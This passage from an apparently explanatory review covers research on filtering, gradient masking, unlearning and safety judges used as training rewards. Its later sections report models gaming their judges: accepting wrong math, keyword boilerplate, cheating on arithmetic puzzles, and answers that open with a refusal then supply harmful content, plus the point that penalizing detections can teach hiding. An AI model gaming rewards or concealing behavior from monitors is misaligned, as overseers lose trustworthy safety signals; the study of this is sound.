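Rathi and Radford conclude that "even bad classifiers can be made into good filters", but they tested this with their best classifier. Lowering the threshold works if the missed items score just below it, as they often will with a good classifier. It wouldn't correct the random label flips in the noise experiment, which didn't depend on scores. It also may not help with kinds of text the labeler fails to recognize. If a labeler trained on English gives a Portuguese laboratory protocol a score near zero, a threshold low enough to catch the protocol would also flag most of the corpus.

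### Labelers trained by weaker labelers

A labeler often learns from another model's labels, so it matters whether it copies that model's mistakes or corrects them. Rathi and Radford trained weak token and document classifiers based on a 13-million-parameter model and had them label new examples. They then trained larger, 224-million-parameter classifiers on those labels and measured accuracy against the better labels they had started with. The larger token classifier was more accurate than its weak teachers, but the larger document classifier was consistently less accurate than its teachers.

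They don't explain the difference, but the number of examples may be part of it. Their training data had 8.2 million labeled tokens but only 128,000 documents, and errors average out better over more examples. In another experiment that fits this explanation, they had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or sentences, then gave each token the label of its document or sentence. This labels the word "the" as medical in every medical document, but "the" is just as common elsewhere, so a classifier can learn that it doesn't indicate medical text. Token classifiers trained on these crude labels were only slightly less accurate, and the filters based on them still worked, although they fell further behind as the trained models grew.

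The document classifiers behind SafeLM and Deep Ignorance had much larger models as teachers, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but it does make it seem less likely that a document classifier would correct its teacher's mistakes. Strong teachers may also become harder to find. Rathi and Radford used labeling models far more capable than the ones they trained, but a developer training the most capable model in the world would have no stronger model to label its data.

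### Refusing questions about missing knowledge

Filtering out toxic text can make a model worse at recognizing toxicity, so filtering out medical text might make it worse at recognizing medical questions. A developer would still want the model to refuse such questions rather than make up answers. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

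The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think the task is easy after token removal because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is different, since an insult can consist entirely of familiar words. If they're right, a token-filtered model should have trouble telling one removed subject from another. Small token-filtered models were indeed much worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed both subjects would therefore struggle to train a model to refuse questions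 about one and refer people who ask about the other to a doctor.

### Learning the target in a removable part

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a different way to deal with missed text. As in Anthropic's later network with removable compartments, the model does learn the target, but developers try to confine what it learns to a part that they can delete. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking, which works as follows:

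1. Before training, developers reserve a small part of every layer for the target. In the Spanish experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons.
2. They sort the training text into labeled target text, text they are confident is harmless, and unlabeled text. Any target text that the labeler missed ends up in the unlabeled group.
3. On labeled target text, the whole network makes predictions, and the training software calculates how each parameter should change to improve them. These changes are the gradient. The software then sets the changes outside the reserved part to zero, so only the reserved part learns.
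4. On the confidently harmless text, the software switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
5. On unlabeled text, the whole network trains normally.
6. After training, developers set all reserved parameters to zero.

The fifth step lets missed Spanish stories change any part of the network, but Cloud and colleagues suggested that an effect they call absorption limits the damage. By the time a missed story comes up, training on labeled stories has already built Spanish vocabulary and grammar into the reserved part. That part is also active during unlabeled text, so it already predicts much of the story correctly. This leaves less error to correct, and the corrections mostly strengthen the existing Spanish features, so the rest of the network changes little.

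In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues confined learning about a single token, "California", to one dimension of a model's internal state. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't confined.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption by measuring how strongly unlabeled text would change each part of a trained model. Spanish text changed the reserved part much more than English text did, relative to the size of the parameters. But it changed the rest of the network only slightly less than English did, so the sizes of the changes don't fully explain why so little Spanish remained after deletion.

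### Leakage

To measure how much Spanish got into the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues defined leakage. They took a model trained with masking, deleted its reserved part and tested how well it still predicted Spanish. They then estimated how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need in its training data to do equally well:

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training / Spanish tokens missed by the labeler

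In one run, the labeler missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. A filter would need to catch 99.87% of the Spanish text to match masking with a labeler that caught 80%.

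In this 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when the labeler missed up to 40% of the Spanish text.

These leakage figures may be too low. Deleting part of a network can make it assign far too low a probability to Spanish words, so its predictions understate its knowledge of Spanish. In their other tests, Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the model's output probabilities before measuring its loss, but they left out the correction when measuring leakage to keep the comparison between model sizes simple.

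Masking also made the model slightly worse at English. When the labeler missed 1% of Spanish text, the masked model finished training with about the same English loss as a filtered model had after 80% of its training. Shilov and colleagues tried many combinations of misses and false alarms. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering whenever the labeler missed anything, especially when recall was between 40% and 80%, but it usually left the model worse at English. With a nearly perfect labeler, filtering would be the better choice because it harms English less.

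### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues also tested masking with a real labeler's errors. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's classifier. Each article got only its highest-scoring topic, so an article on antibiotics might be labeled as medicine and end up in the unlabeled text with its biology content intact.

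The experiments compared masking against two filters. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, while the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives the results as compute penalties. A penalty of 95% means an unfiltered model could have done equally well with 5% of the compute.

| | Weak filter | Strict filter | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (target) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
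| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology and did less damage to neighboring subjects than the strict filter, though far more than the weak one. On general subjects, its penalty was about 5% of training compute (Shilov and colleagues also give 6%). The filters have negative penalties there because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so general articles replaced those the filters had dropped. A developer choosing between masking and the weak filter would have to decide whether removing a little more biology was worth losing a third of the effective compute on medicine and chemistry.

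Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biology and measured how many biology tokens each needed to catch up with the unfiltered model. The model trained with masking and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model that had unlearned biology by fine-tuning needed only 13 million. Masking's small lead over the weak filter mostly disappeared when they compared masked and weakly filtered models that were equally good at general subjects.

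### Random errors are not blind spots

The noise curve and the leakage figures both come from errors that the researchers scattered at random. They probably overstate how much a blind spot with the same number of missed tokens would raise a model's average medical score, because random misses cover more topics. But they probably understate the harm in the most dangerous topic, because a blind spot could leave the model with everything the corpus contains on it.

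Random misses are also the easiest kind for masking to absorb. The missed Spanish stories were just like the labeled ones and even had the same translator, so the Spanish features in the reserved part fitted them equally well. If the corpus had contained three languages and the labeler had caught all the Spanish but missed all the Japanese, the reserved part would have had few features that could absorb the Japanese.

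The Wikipedia errors were more realistic, but the same classifier assigned topics to both the training and test articles. If it systematically labels a branch of biology as medicine, the biology test leaves that branch out.

Cloud and colleagues provide some evidence that absorption can extend beyond the labeled tokens. In a model with 700 million parameters, they confined learning on just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to a reserved part of the model, then deleted that part and repaired the damage with some ordinary training. Even after they retrained the model on two papers from WMDP's biology forget set, its loss on other papers from that set was 0.18 higher than before deletion, compared with only 0.03 higher on ordinary web text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the result, so the deletion had also affected the words around them. But those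 words came from papers full of the labeled tokens, whereas text in a true blind spot might contain none.

The closest test so far appears in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for solving arithmetic puzzles, which it could also cheat on in three ways. Their labeler caught every case of one kind of cheating and none of the other two. They confined learning from the flagged answers to a removable part of the model, which they deleted after training. The finished model cheated on 1.6% of puzzles, down from 4.7% before this training.

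That is a good result for a labeler deliberately made to miss some kinds of cheating, but it may not carry over to training on a fixed corpus. The model hardly took up the two undetected kinds of cheating during training, apparently because the detected kind already earned the reward. With a fixed corpus, the model trains on the documents a labeler misses, whatever else it learns. In some smaller experiments by Ward and colleagues, the model did keep using undetected kinds of cheating, and deletion still removed them. But they call their evidence for absorption weak, and in exploratory tests they didn't find the clear difference in gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported. Ward and colleagues also say that the method can fail when what the removable part learns from detected cheating doesn't generalize to the undetected kinds. In their largest experiment, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter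 model, they again chose the labels at random.

### Two trends with scale

All the models trained from scratch in these experiments are tiny by current standards, so it matters how the results change with size. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Shilov and colleagues expect filters to need more accurate labelers as models grow. They cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in the training data. The number of documents needed to affect a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, so a filter that misses a fixed share of a growing corpus would eventually miss enough documents to affect the model. Poisoned documents are a special case, though, because attackers write them to have as much effect as possible.

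The two views can be reconciled because the compute slowdown is a relative measure. Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much compute and the slowdown from filtering rises from 100-fold to 1,000-fold. By that measure, filtering has become ten times as effective. But the filtered model now matches an unfiltered model trained with ten times as much compute as before, so it has more knowledge of the target. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtered models got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. A developer worried about weapons should care more about how much knowledge of them the model has than about how far it lags behind an unfiltered one.

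Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might work out a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter missed, or from documents it finds with a search tool.

With masking, leakage fell steadily between models with 8 million and 64 million parameters, which seems the more encouraging trend. But leakage is a share of the missed text, and the largest of these models trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest. The total amount of Spanish that leaked therefore fell only if leakage shrank by more than a factor of eight.

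## Unlearning: choosing the wrong things to forget

Unlike filtering and gradient masking, unlearning works on a finished model, so developers can use it when they discover a problem late or start from someone else's model. Unlearning is easier to undo than filtering, as Shilov and colleagues found with biology. It also depends on a forget set, which a person or a model has to choose.

Most methods train on the forget set and the retain set together, with a combined loss:

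loss = forget loss + *γ* × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, while the retain loss rises as the model gets worse at the retain set. *γ* sets the weight of the retain loss.

One widely used method is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), from the makers of WMDP. It works on activations, the numbers that a layer of the model computes for a text. Let *M*(*x*) be the activations for a text *x* in the model during unlearning, and *M*₀(*x*) those in the original model. Before training, developers draw a random direction *u* and choose a length *c*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, give the two losses as follows:

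forget loss = average of ‖*M*(*x*) − *c*·*u*‖² over the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖*M*(*x*) − *M*₀(*x*)‖² over the retain set

The forget loss pushes every text in the forget set toward the same meaningless point, which leaves later layers with nothing useful to work on. The retain loss holds the activations for the retain set where they were. Neither formula depends on whether a text is dangerous, so a text's fate depends on where the selector put it:

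| | In the forget set | In the retain set | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target text** | The model loses it, as intended | Training protects it by mistake | Depends on its similarity to the forget set |
| **Harmless text** | The model loses it by mistake | Training protects it, as intended | Depends on its similarity to the forget set |

If similar texts are in both sets, the two losses work against each other. Suppose the same text is in both with equal weight, and training can move its activations freely. The combined loss is then lowest at

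*M*(*x*) = (*c*·*u* + *γ* × *M*₀(*x*)) / (1 + *γ*)

With *γ* = 3, the activations move only a quarter of the way to the random point. Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, found this conflict in an earlier version of their method. When they used their general biology papers as the retain set, the model relearned the knowledge it was supposed to lose, so they used general Wikipedia text instead. That avoids the conflict, but harmless biology is then in neither set, so nothing directly protects it.

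### Facts the model never knew, and facts left out

A person who asks a company to delete what its model has learned about them can't see what that is, so they may leave out facts the model has learned and include facts it hasn't. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this forget-set misalignment in *Confess What You Know*. They studied it with TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, which let them control what the model had learned.

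Kim and colleagues picked 20 authors as targets and sorted 15 facts about each into three groups of five. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the first two groups and on everything about the other 180 authors, but not on the third group. They then made two forget sets. One contained only the first group, so it left out five facts per author that the model had learned. The other contained the first and third groups, so half of its facts were new to the model.

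They used gradient ascent, which changes the parameters to make the correct answers less likely, with no retain loss. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer after 60 steps:

| | Before | Forget set of known facts | Never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known facts left out | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

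After unlearning, the model gave lower probability to the facts left out of the first forget set, but the drop was barely larger than for facts about unrelated authors. Unlearning five facts about an author had almost no effect on the other five beyond this general drop.

Adding never-learned facts barely improved forgetting, but it greatly increased the damage to facts about other authors. The increase was far smaller in the answers the models wrote, where overlap with the correct answers about other authors fell from 0.991 to 0.640 in the first run and 0.609 in the second. Kim and colleagues call the extra damage severe, but only one of their two measures supports that. A retain loss would probably have prevented some of the damage in both runs.

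To explain the damage, they compare the gradients for different sets of facts. If *g*(forget) is the gradient for the forget set, *g*(other) the gradient for some other text, and *η* the step size, one step of gradient ascent changes the loss on the other text by about

*η* × ⟨*g*(forget), *g*(other)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when both gradients are large and point the same way. The inner product with other authors' facts was small for known facts and much larger for never-learned facts. A model that has never learned an author's birthplace can still give the right city some probability, because it has learned how such answers usually read. Lowering that probability damages this general ability, since there is no stored fact to remove.

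The size of the gradients probably matters too. Gradient ascent pushes down the score of a correct token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. The push is 0.005 at *p* = 0.995 and 0.8 at *p* = 0.2, which is 160 times as strong. Early in training, the facts the model doesn't know therefore have the largest effect on its updates.

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to let the model help choose. They ask it to list everything it remembers about a person, and GPT-4o splits the list into single facts and turns them into questions. The model then answers each question five times, and the researchers drop facts that it doesn't reproduce consistently. They compared this with two simpler ways of getting a model to produce a forget set, using the 400 original TOFU questions about the 20 authors as reference labels:

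| Selection method | Items | Recall of taught facts | Items outside the taught facts | Increase in loss on other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 392 | 18% | 91% | 3.53 |
| Open-ended questions (as in the RWKU benchmark) | 4,000 | 16% | 68% | 0.31 |
| Listing with consistency check | 300 | 38% | 54% | 0.11 |

The best selector still missed most of the taught facts, and more than half of the items it chose were not among them. Its actual recall is somewhat higher than its score, because the scoring gave no credit when several small items together covered one longer answer. The loss on other authors rose with the share of wrong items, but the three forget sets also differ in size and style, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled test.

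### Incomplete and rewritten text

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a milder error, in which every text belongs in the forget set but is incomplete or reworded. They applied RMU to Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, with WMDP's biology papers as the forget set. In one version they hid 30% of the tokens at random. In another, a language model rewrote each text. A third version also added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words.

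| Forget set | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Original text | 32.3% | 56.9% |
| 30% of tokens hidden | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Rewritten | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| Rewritten with a watermark | 31.3% | 56.9% |

Unlearning became noticeably less effective when Wang and colleagues hid more than about 30% of the tokens. A watermark strong enough to garble the text also weakened unlearning, leaving WMDP accuracy at 37.6%.

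They ran a second test on a model that had memorized the Harry Potter books, using negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. Every version of the forget set almost completely stopped the model from reciting the books. But the model's score on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell more with the rewritten text (from 66.9 to 50.7) than with the original text (from 66.9 to 57.2).

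In the WMDP test, models that had unlearned from altered text got nearly the same questions wrong as the model that had unlearned from the original text. The overlap was over 93%, whereas independent errors at these rates would overlap by about half. This suggests that the models lost the same knowledge, although they might also tend to guess the same letter.

Wang and colleagues think that unlearning depends on a small number of important words, most of which survive changes to the text. When OpenAI's o3-mini picked out such words in the original and rewritten texts, 94.5% of them overlapped. Repeated words are also more likely to survive when tokens are hidden at random. If a one-token term occurs three times and each token has a 30% chance of being hidden, the chance of losing all three is 2.7%. If each token has a 70% chance, it is 34%.

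Unlearning from the selected words alone worked about as well as unlearning from the full text. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers had told o3-mini to select any word related to chemistry, biology or disease. RMU may work without the missing detail because it responds to biological vocabulary in general. When the researchers gave an unlearned model a passage from the forget set about using viruses to deliver vaccines, it continued with little more than punctuation and line breaks. The average MMLU score covers many subjects, so it could easily hide damage confined to biology.

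### Why a damaged text may matter less than a wrong one

The forget loss is an average over texts, so each text contributes its own gradient to the parameter update. A virology paper with a third of its words missing still produces activations typical of virology, so its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the full paper's. Small random deviations partly cancel out across papers. A text that doesn't belong in the forget set contributes a gradient in a different direction, which the correct texts don't cancel. A fact left out of the forget set contributes no gradient.

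The evidence for this contrast is thin, because neither study tested both kinds of error. Wang and colleagues used RMU with a retain loss on papers that overlap in subject. Kim and colleagues used gradient ascent with no retain loss on invented facts that are mostly unrelated. The different results could come from the method or the data as much as from the kind of error.

Leaving out whole texts can also be harmless. For the RMU runs, Wang and colleagues sampled only 800 passages of 512 tokens from a collection of more than 24,000 papers, and unlearning still worked, presumably because the sampled passages covered the same subjects as those left out. In TOFU, an author's birthplace doesn't reveal their father's job, so no other fact could replace a missing one. The harm may depend on whether the forget set contains a substitute for the lost material, be it a word or a whole paper. Leaving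 out every paper on one virus would then be much worse than leaving out the same number at random.

Factually wrong items may also do little harm. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own forget set about a person, without checking whether the items were correct. Unlearning worked about as well as with forget sets based on outside sources such as Wikipedia. If some of the model's items were wrong, the question format probably limited the harm, because the answer to each question is the name of the person to forget and training penalizes only the answer. A question that gives the wrong year for a Taylor Swift song still teaches the model not to answer "Taylor Swift", as intended. The never-learned facts in Kim and colleagues' study differ because they gave the model nothing to forget.

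### Facts from which a model can work out the target

A forget set can contain every target fact and still fail, because the model may be able to infer the target from what it keeps. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can work it out if it knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, developed a way to choose which supporting facts to delete as well:

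1. They ask the model for facts about the people in the target fact and follow these from person to person, looking for chains that connect the two. They also decode the model's internal activations to find related names that it didn't mention.
2. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges whether each chain really implies the target. The researchers then keep only chains whose facts the original model knows.
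3. An algorithm finds the minimum cut, the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain. The cost of deleting a fact is the model's confidence in it.

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.7 that he is Ginny's father, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother, and 0.6 that she is Ginny's mother. Deleting all four facts removes a total confidence of 3.0. Deleting only the two about Ginny also breaks both chains of inference but removes a total of 1.3.

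Wang, Niu and colleagues tried this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books with two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. Their main score measures how thoroughly unlearning breaks the supporting chains. A chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong, and otherwise gets partial credit for lost confidence. They also checked whether the model gave the same answers as before about nearby facts outside the chains. These are the results for Qwen with NPO:

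| Forget set | Examples | Chain-breaking score | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.794 | 88.9% |
| Targets only, enlarged | 236 | 0.893 | 87.0% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.926 | 77.7% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 616 | 0.965 | 64.7% |

The fairest comparison is with an enlarged forget set of equal size, because a larger forget set means more training. Across five unlearning methods, adding the minimum cut raised the score by an average of 0.16 over the small set of targets, but by only 0.07 over the set of equal size. The gains at equal size ranged from 0.033 to 0.167, and nearby knowledge got worse every time. With plain NPO, the score rose by 0.033 while unchanged nearby answers fell by more than nine percentage points. The tradeoff was much better when NPO included a retain loss, with the score rising from 0.716 to 0.883 and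 unchanged nearby answers falling from 92.4% to 89.1%.

The score also favors the minimum cut, because it tests the supporting facts that this method deletes, not whether the model can still infer the target. It can't distinguish forgetting from general damage either. When Wang, Niu and colleagues used NPO to delete all the supporting facts from Gemma, the model scored a perfect 1.000, but all its nearby answers changed and its score on a reasoning test fell to zero.

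Deleting only the targets broke most of Qwen's chains, whereas Kim and colleagues found almost no specific effect on omitted facts. One reason may be that family relationships are more closely connected than TOFU's invented facts. The training method also matters. When Wang, Niu and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, the score for deleting only the targets with NPO fell from 0.794 to −0.168, meaning that confidence in the chains tended to rise.

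### Harmless text that resembles the target

Supporting facts are often harmless, so this method damages harmless knowledge on purpose. Unlearning also damages other harmless knowledge because the model represents it much as it represents the target. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the retain set into an adjacent part that is closely related to the forget set and a remote part, and measures the damage to each.

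One of their experiments used sentences from ToxiGen and RoBERTa, a small language model that they trained to classify sentences as toxic or normal. They first gave it a bias by labeling every sentence about LGBTQ people as normal. The toxic sentences among these became the forget set, and the harmless ones became the adjacent set. Successful unlearning would make the classifier stop calling the toxic sentences normal without changing its view of the harmless ones. The table gives results on test sentences:

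| Method | Toxic LGBTQ sentences still called normal | Accuracy on harmless LGBTQ sentences | Accuracy on other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 78.1% | 95.5% | 85.6% |
| SalUn | 12.4% | 57.6% | 81.1% |
| GDR | 19.8% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 14.3% | 85.9% | 85.2% |

After unlearning with SalUn, an existing method, the classifier labeled 42% of the harmless sentences about LGBTQ people as toxic, up from less than 5%. Toxicity filters produce the same false positives, but here an attempt to correct a labeling error caused them.

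An average over the whole retain set can hide such damage. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues made an image classifier forget aquarium fish, one of 100 kinds of image. With one existing method, accuracy on the four other kinds of fish fell from 80% to 3%, while accuracy on the 95 remaining kinds fell only from 85% to 82%. The average over all 99 fell from 85% to 79%.

Cheng and colleagues' own method has two stages. The first raises the loss on the forget set while holding it steady on the remote set. The second repairs the adjacent set, using only changes that should leave the other two losses the same. At first, this repair brought back some of the forgotten material. If two forgotten items each have a loss of 5, and one falls to 0 while the other rises to 10, the average is still 5, but the model now gets the first item right. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changes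 in how the losses were distributed across items.

All of these models are classifiers, and in the main examples the forget set and the adjacent set share a label, which makes them unusually hard to separate. Li, Zhang and colleagues studied models that write text. When they used NPO to make a model forget famous people, its score on questions about those people fell from 0.68 to 0.33, and its score on related facts that it should have kept fell from 0.69 to 0.40. The damage extended beyond closely related facts. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, from 42% to 41%, but the score on TriviaQA, a general trivia test, fell from 0.41 to 0.17.

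RMU may be particularly prone to this problem. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes such methods for disturbing activations regardless of which features they represent. If a text on dangerous virology and one on vaccines share most of their features, pushing the first text's activations toward a random point will likely move the second's as well.

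Cheng and colleagues' repair needs a correctly labeled adjacent set, and choosing that set can also go wrong. For weapons knowledge, even experts may disagree about where the adjacent set begins. Li and colleagues acknowledged that research on viral vectors benefits gene therapy, but they included it in WMDP's target because they judged that wide public access to it would bring little benefit and could do harm.

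## Safety judges used as a training reward

A filter's misses stay fixed during training, but a judge's misses can become more common when its scores serve as the reward.

Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 answers, 200 of them harmful, and flags 180 of the harmful ones and nothing else. If developers drop the flagged answers and train on the rest, 20 of the remaining 820 answers, or 2.4%, are harmful. Running the judge again would flag none of the 820, but the number of harmful answers would stay at 20 however long the model trained on that set.

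In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers for the judge to score. Suppose the undetected harmful answers earn slightly more reward than the harmless ones, perhaps because they are more useful to the person asking, and each round of training multiplies their odds by 1.5. The odds start at 20 to 800:

| Rounds of training | Odds of undetected harm | Share of answers | Harm the judge finds |
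|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 2.4% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 16% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.44 | 59% | 0% |

By the judge's count, this model is perfectly safe throughout.

### A test with math answers

Math problems are a good place to look for this effect, because researchers can check the true answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on grade-school math, rewarding them when a judge accepted their solutions. The judge didn't have the correct answers. Training used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favors those that score above the group's average. These are results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters on new problems, before training and after 150 steps:

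| Judge | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Rewarding this model for truly correct answers didn't clearly improve its accuracy either, so judging errors don't explain the flat result under the largest judge, though they probably explain the two declines. More accurate judges generally ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, but even the largest one accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

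A judge usually has several weaknesses, and the model may never find some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one a model would exploit first by multiplying two rates:

exposure = how often the model produces the flaw × how often the judge accepts it

A flaw's exposure is the rate at which the judge accepts it multiplied by the rate at which the model produces it. A flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the model produces once in 10,000 answers has an exposure of 0.00009. A flaw that the judge accepts 30% of the time and the model produces once in 100 answers has an exposure of 0.003, so the model should exploit that one first. In the 12 main training runs where a model exploited its judge, the first flaw it exploited always had the highest exposure, but it was the flaw the judge accepted most readily in only half of them. Testing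 a judge by itself is therefore not enough. However, Lyu and colleagues had to add the flaws to the models' earlier training data, because the original model almost never produced them.

Optimization can have this effect without changing a model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated system that rewrote a model's instructions to raise the model's score from an LLM judge. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the system had the model begin every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small sample used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

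### Jev as a safety reward

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) ran the corresponding experiment for safety in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. Their main judge was Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options and writes no text. At about $2 per run, it is cheap enough to score every answer during training. The researchers asked it whether each answer meaningfully helps cause harm.

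Jev counted as confident when it gave either "harmful" or "not harmful" a probability of at least 93%. A stronger judge could then check the uncertain cases. A confident miss is a harmful answer that Jev confidently labels "not harmful", so the stronger judge never receives it.

Lee and colleagues trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO. Their pool of 12,000 prompts was 40% harmful, 30% borderline and 30% ordinary. In each of 300 steps, the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts, or 76,800 answers in all. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. On borderline and ordinary prompts, it was one minus Jev's probability that the answer was a refusal. In a second version, the reward on harmful prompts was 1 if the probability of harm was below 50%, and 0 otherwise.

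A separate safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, labeled all the answers without affecting the reward. The table compares the first 50 steps with the second half of training for four Llama runs. The first two columns of results are percentages of all answers to harmful prompts:

| Reward | Harmful answers | Confident misses | Confident misses as a share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first run | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14% → 18% |
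| Probability, second run | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 13% → 32% |
| 0 or 1, first run | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14% → 24% |
| 0 or 1, second run | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10% → 30% |

With the probability as reward, confident misses became less common in all 11 runs, significantly in seven, but they usually declined more slowly than the harm that Jev caught. With the 0-or-1 reward, they became more common, as in the worked example. HarmBench, a standard benchmark that measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, would not have revealed this increase, because Llama's rate fell from 28.7% to about 16% in both runs with the 0-or-1 reward.

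Lee and colleagues point out that the 0-or-1 reward gives the model less to learn from, because all eight answers to a harmful prompt got the same score 92% of the time. Another possible reason is the way GRPO scales rewards. Suppose seven of the eight answers are refusals with a 0.1% probability of harm, and the eighth is a harmful answer to which Jev gives only 4%. With the 0-or-1 reward, all eight score 1 and the harmful answer gets no penalty. With the probability reward, the refusals score 0.999 and the harmful answer scores 0.96. GRPO divides each answer's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation, so the harmful answer is about 2.5 standard deviations below average, the same penalty as if it had scored 0. Jev can therefore discourage harm that it fails to flag, as long as it gives refusals a slightly better score.

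The evidence against the 0-or-1 reward comes from only two runs on one model. The increase in confident misses was also concentrated in medical and mental-health prompts, where they rose by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points, compared with just over one point on other prompts. But with a second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, the change on the health prompts was not significant.

The probability reward isn't safe with every judge. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, confident misses rose in both runs by gpt-oss's labels, significantly in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers behind the increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe and showed almost no change, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem. More generally, penalizing what a monitor detects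 can teach a model to hide the behavior instead of stopping it.

### Why a second judge may not help

Before training, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on 267 answers that people had labeled harmful. It confidently missed 30 of them. Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, missed 29 when allowed to be uncertain about as many answers as Jev was. The two shared 15 misses, compared with about three if their errors were independent. WildGuard missed 16 of Jev's 30. Using both Jev and Llama Guard would halve the number of confident misses rather than cut it by nine tenths, as it would if their errors were independent. Optimization could still move the model toward the kinds of answer that both pass. A newer version of Jev still had 29 confident misses. Shared misses also distort error estimates that rely on comparing two labelers.

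Some of the shared misses could come from mistakes in the human labels. If a person wrongly labels an answer harmful, every accurate judge will be counted as having missed it.

The other test has the same difficulty. Two people labeled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used the probability reward. Lee and colleagues chose mostly answers that seemed likely to reveal errors, including 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. Only 13.3% of those 60 were harmful according to the final labels, so Qwen3Guard's flags greatly overstated how many harmful answers Jev had missed.

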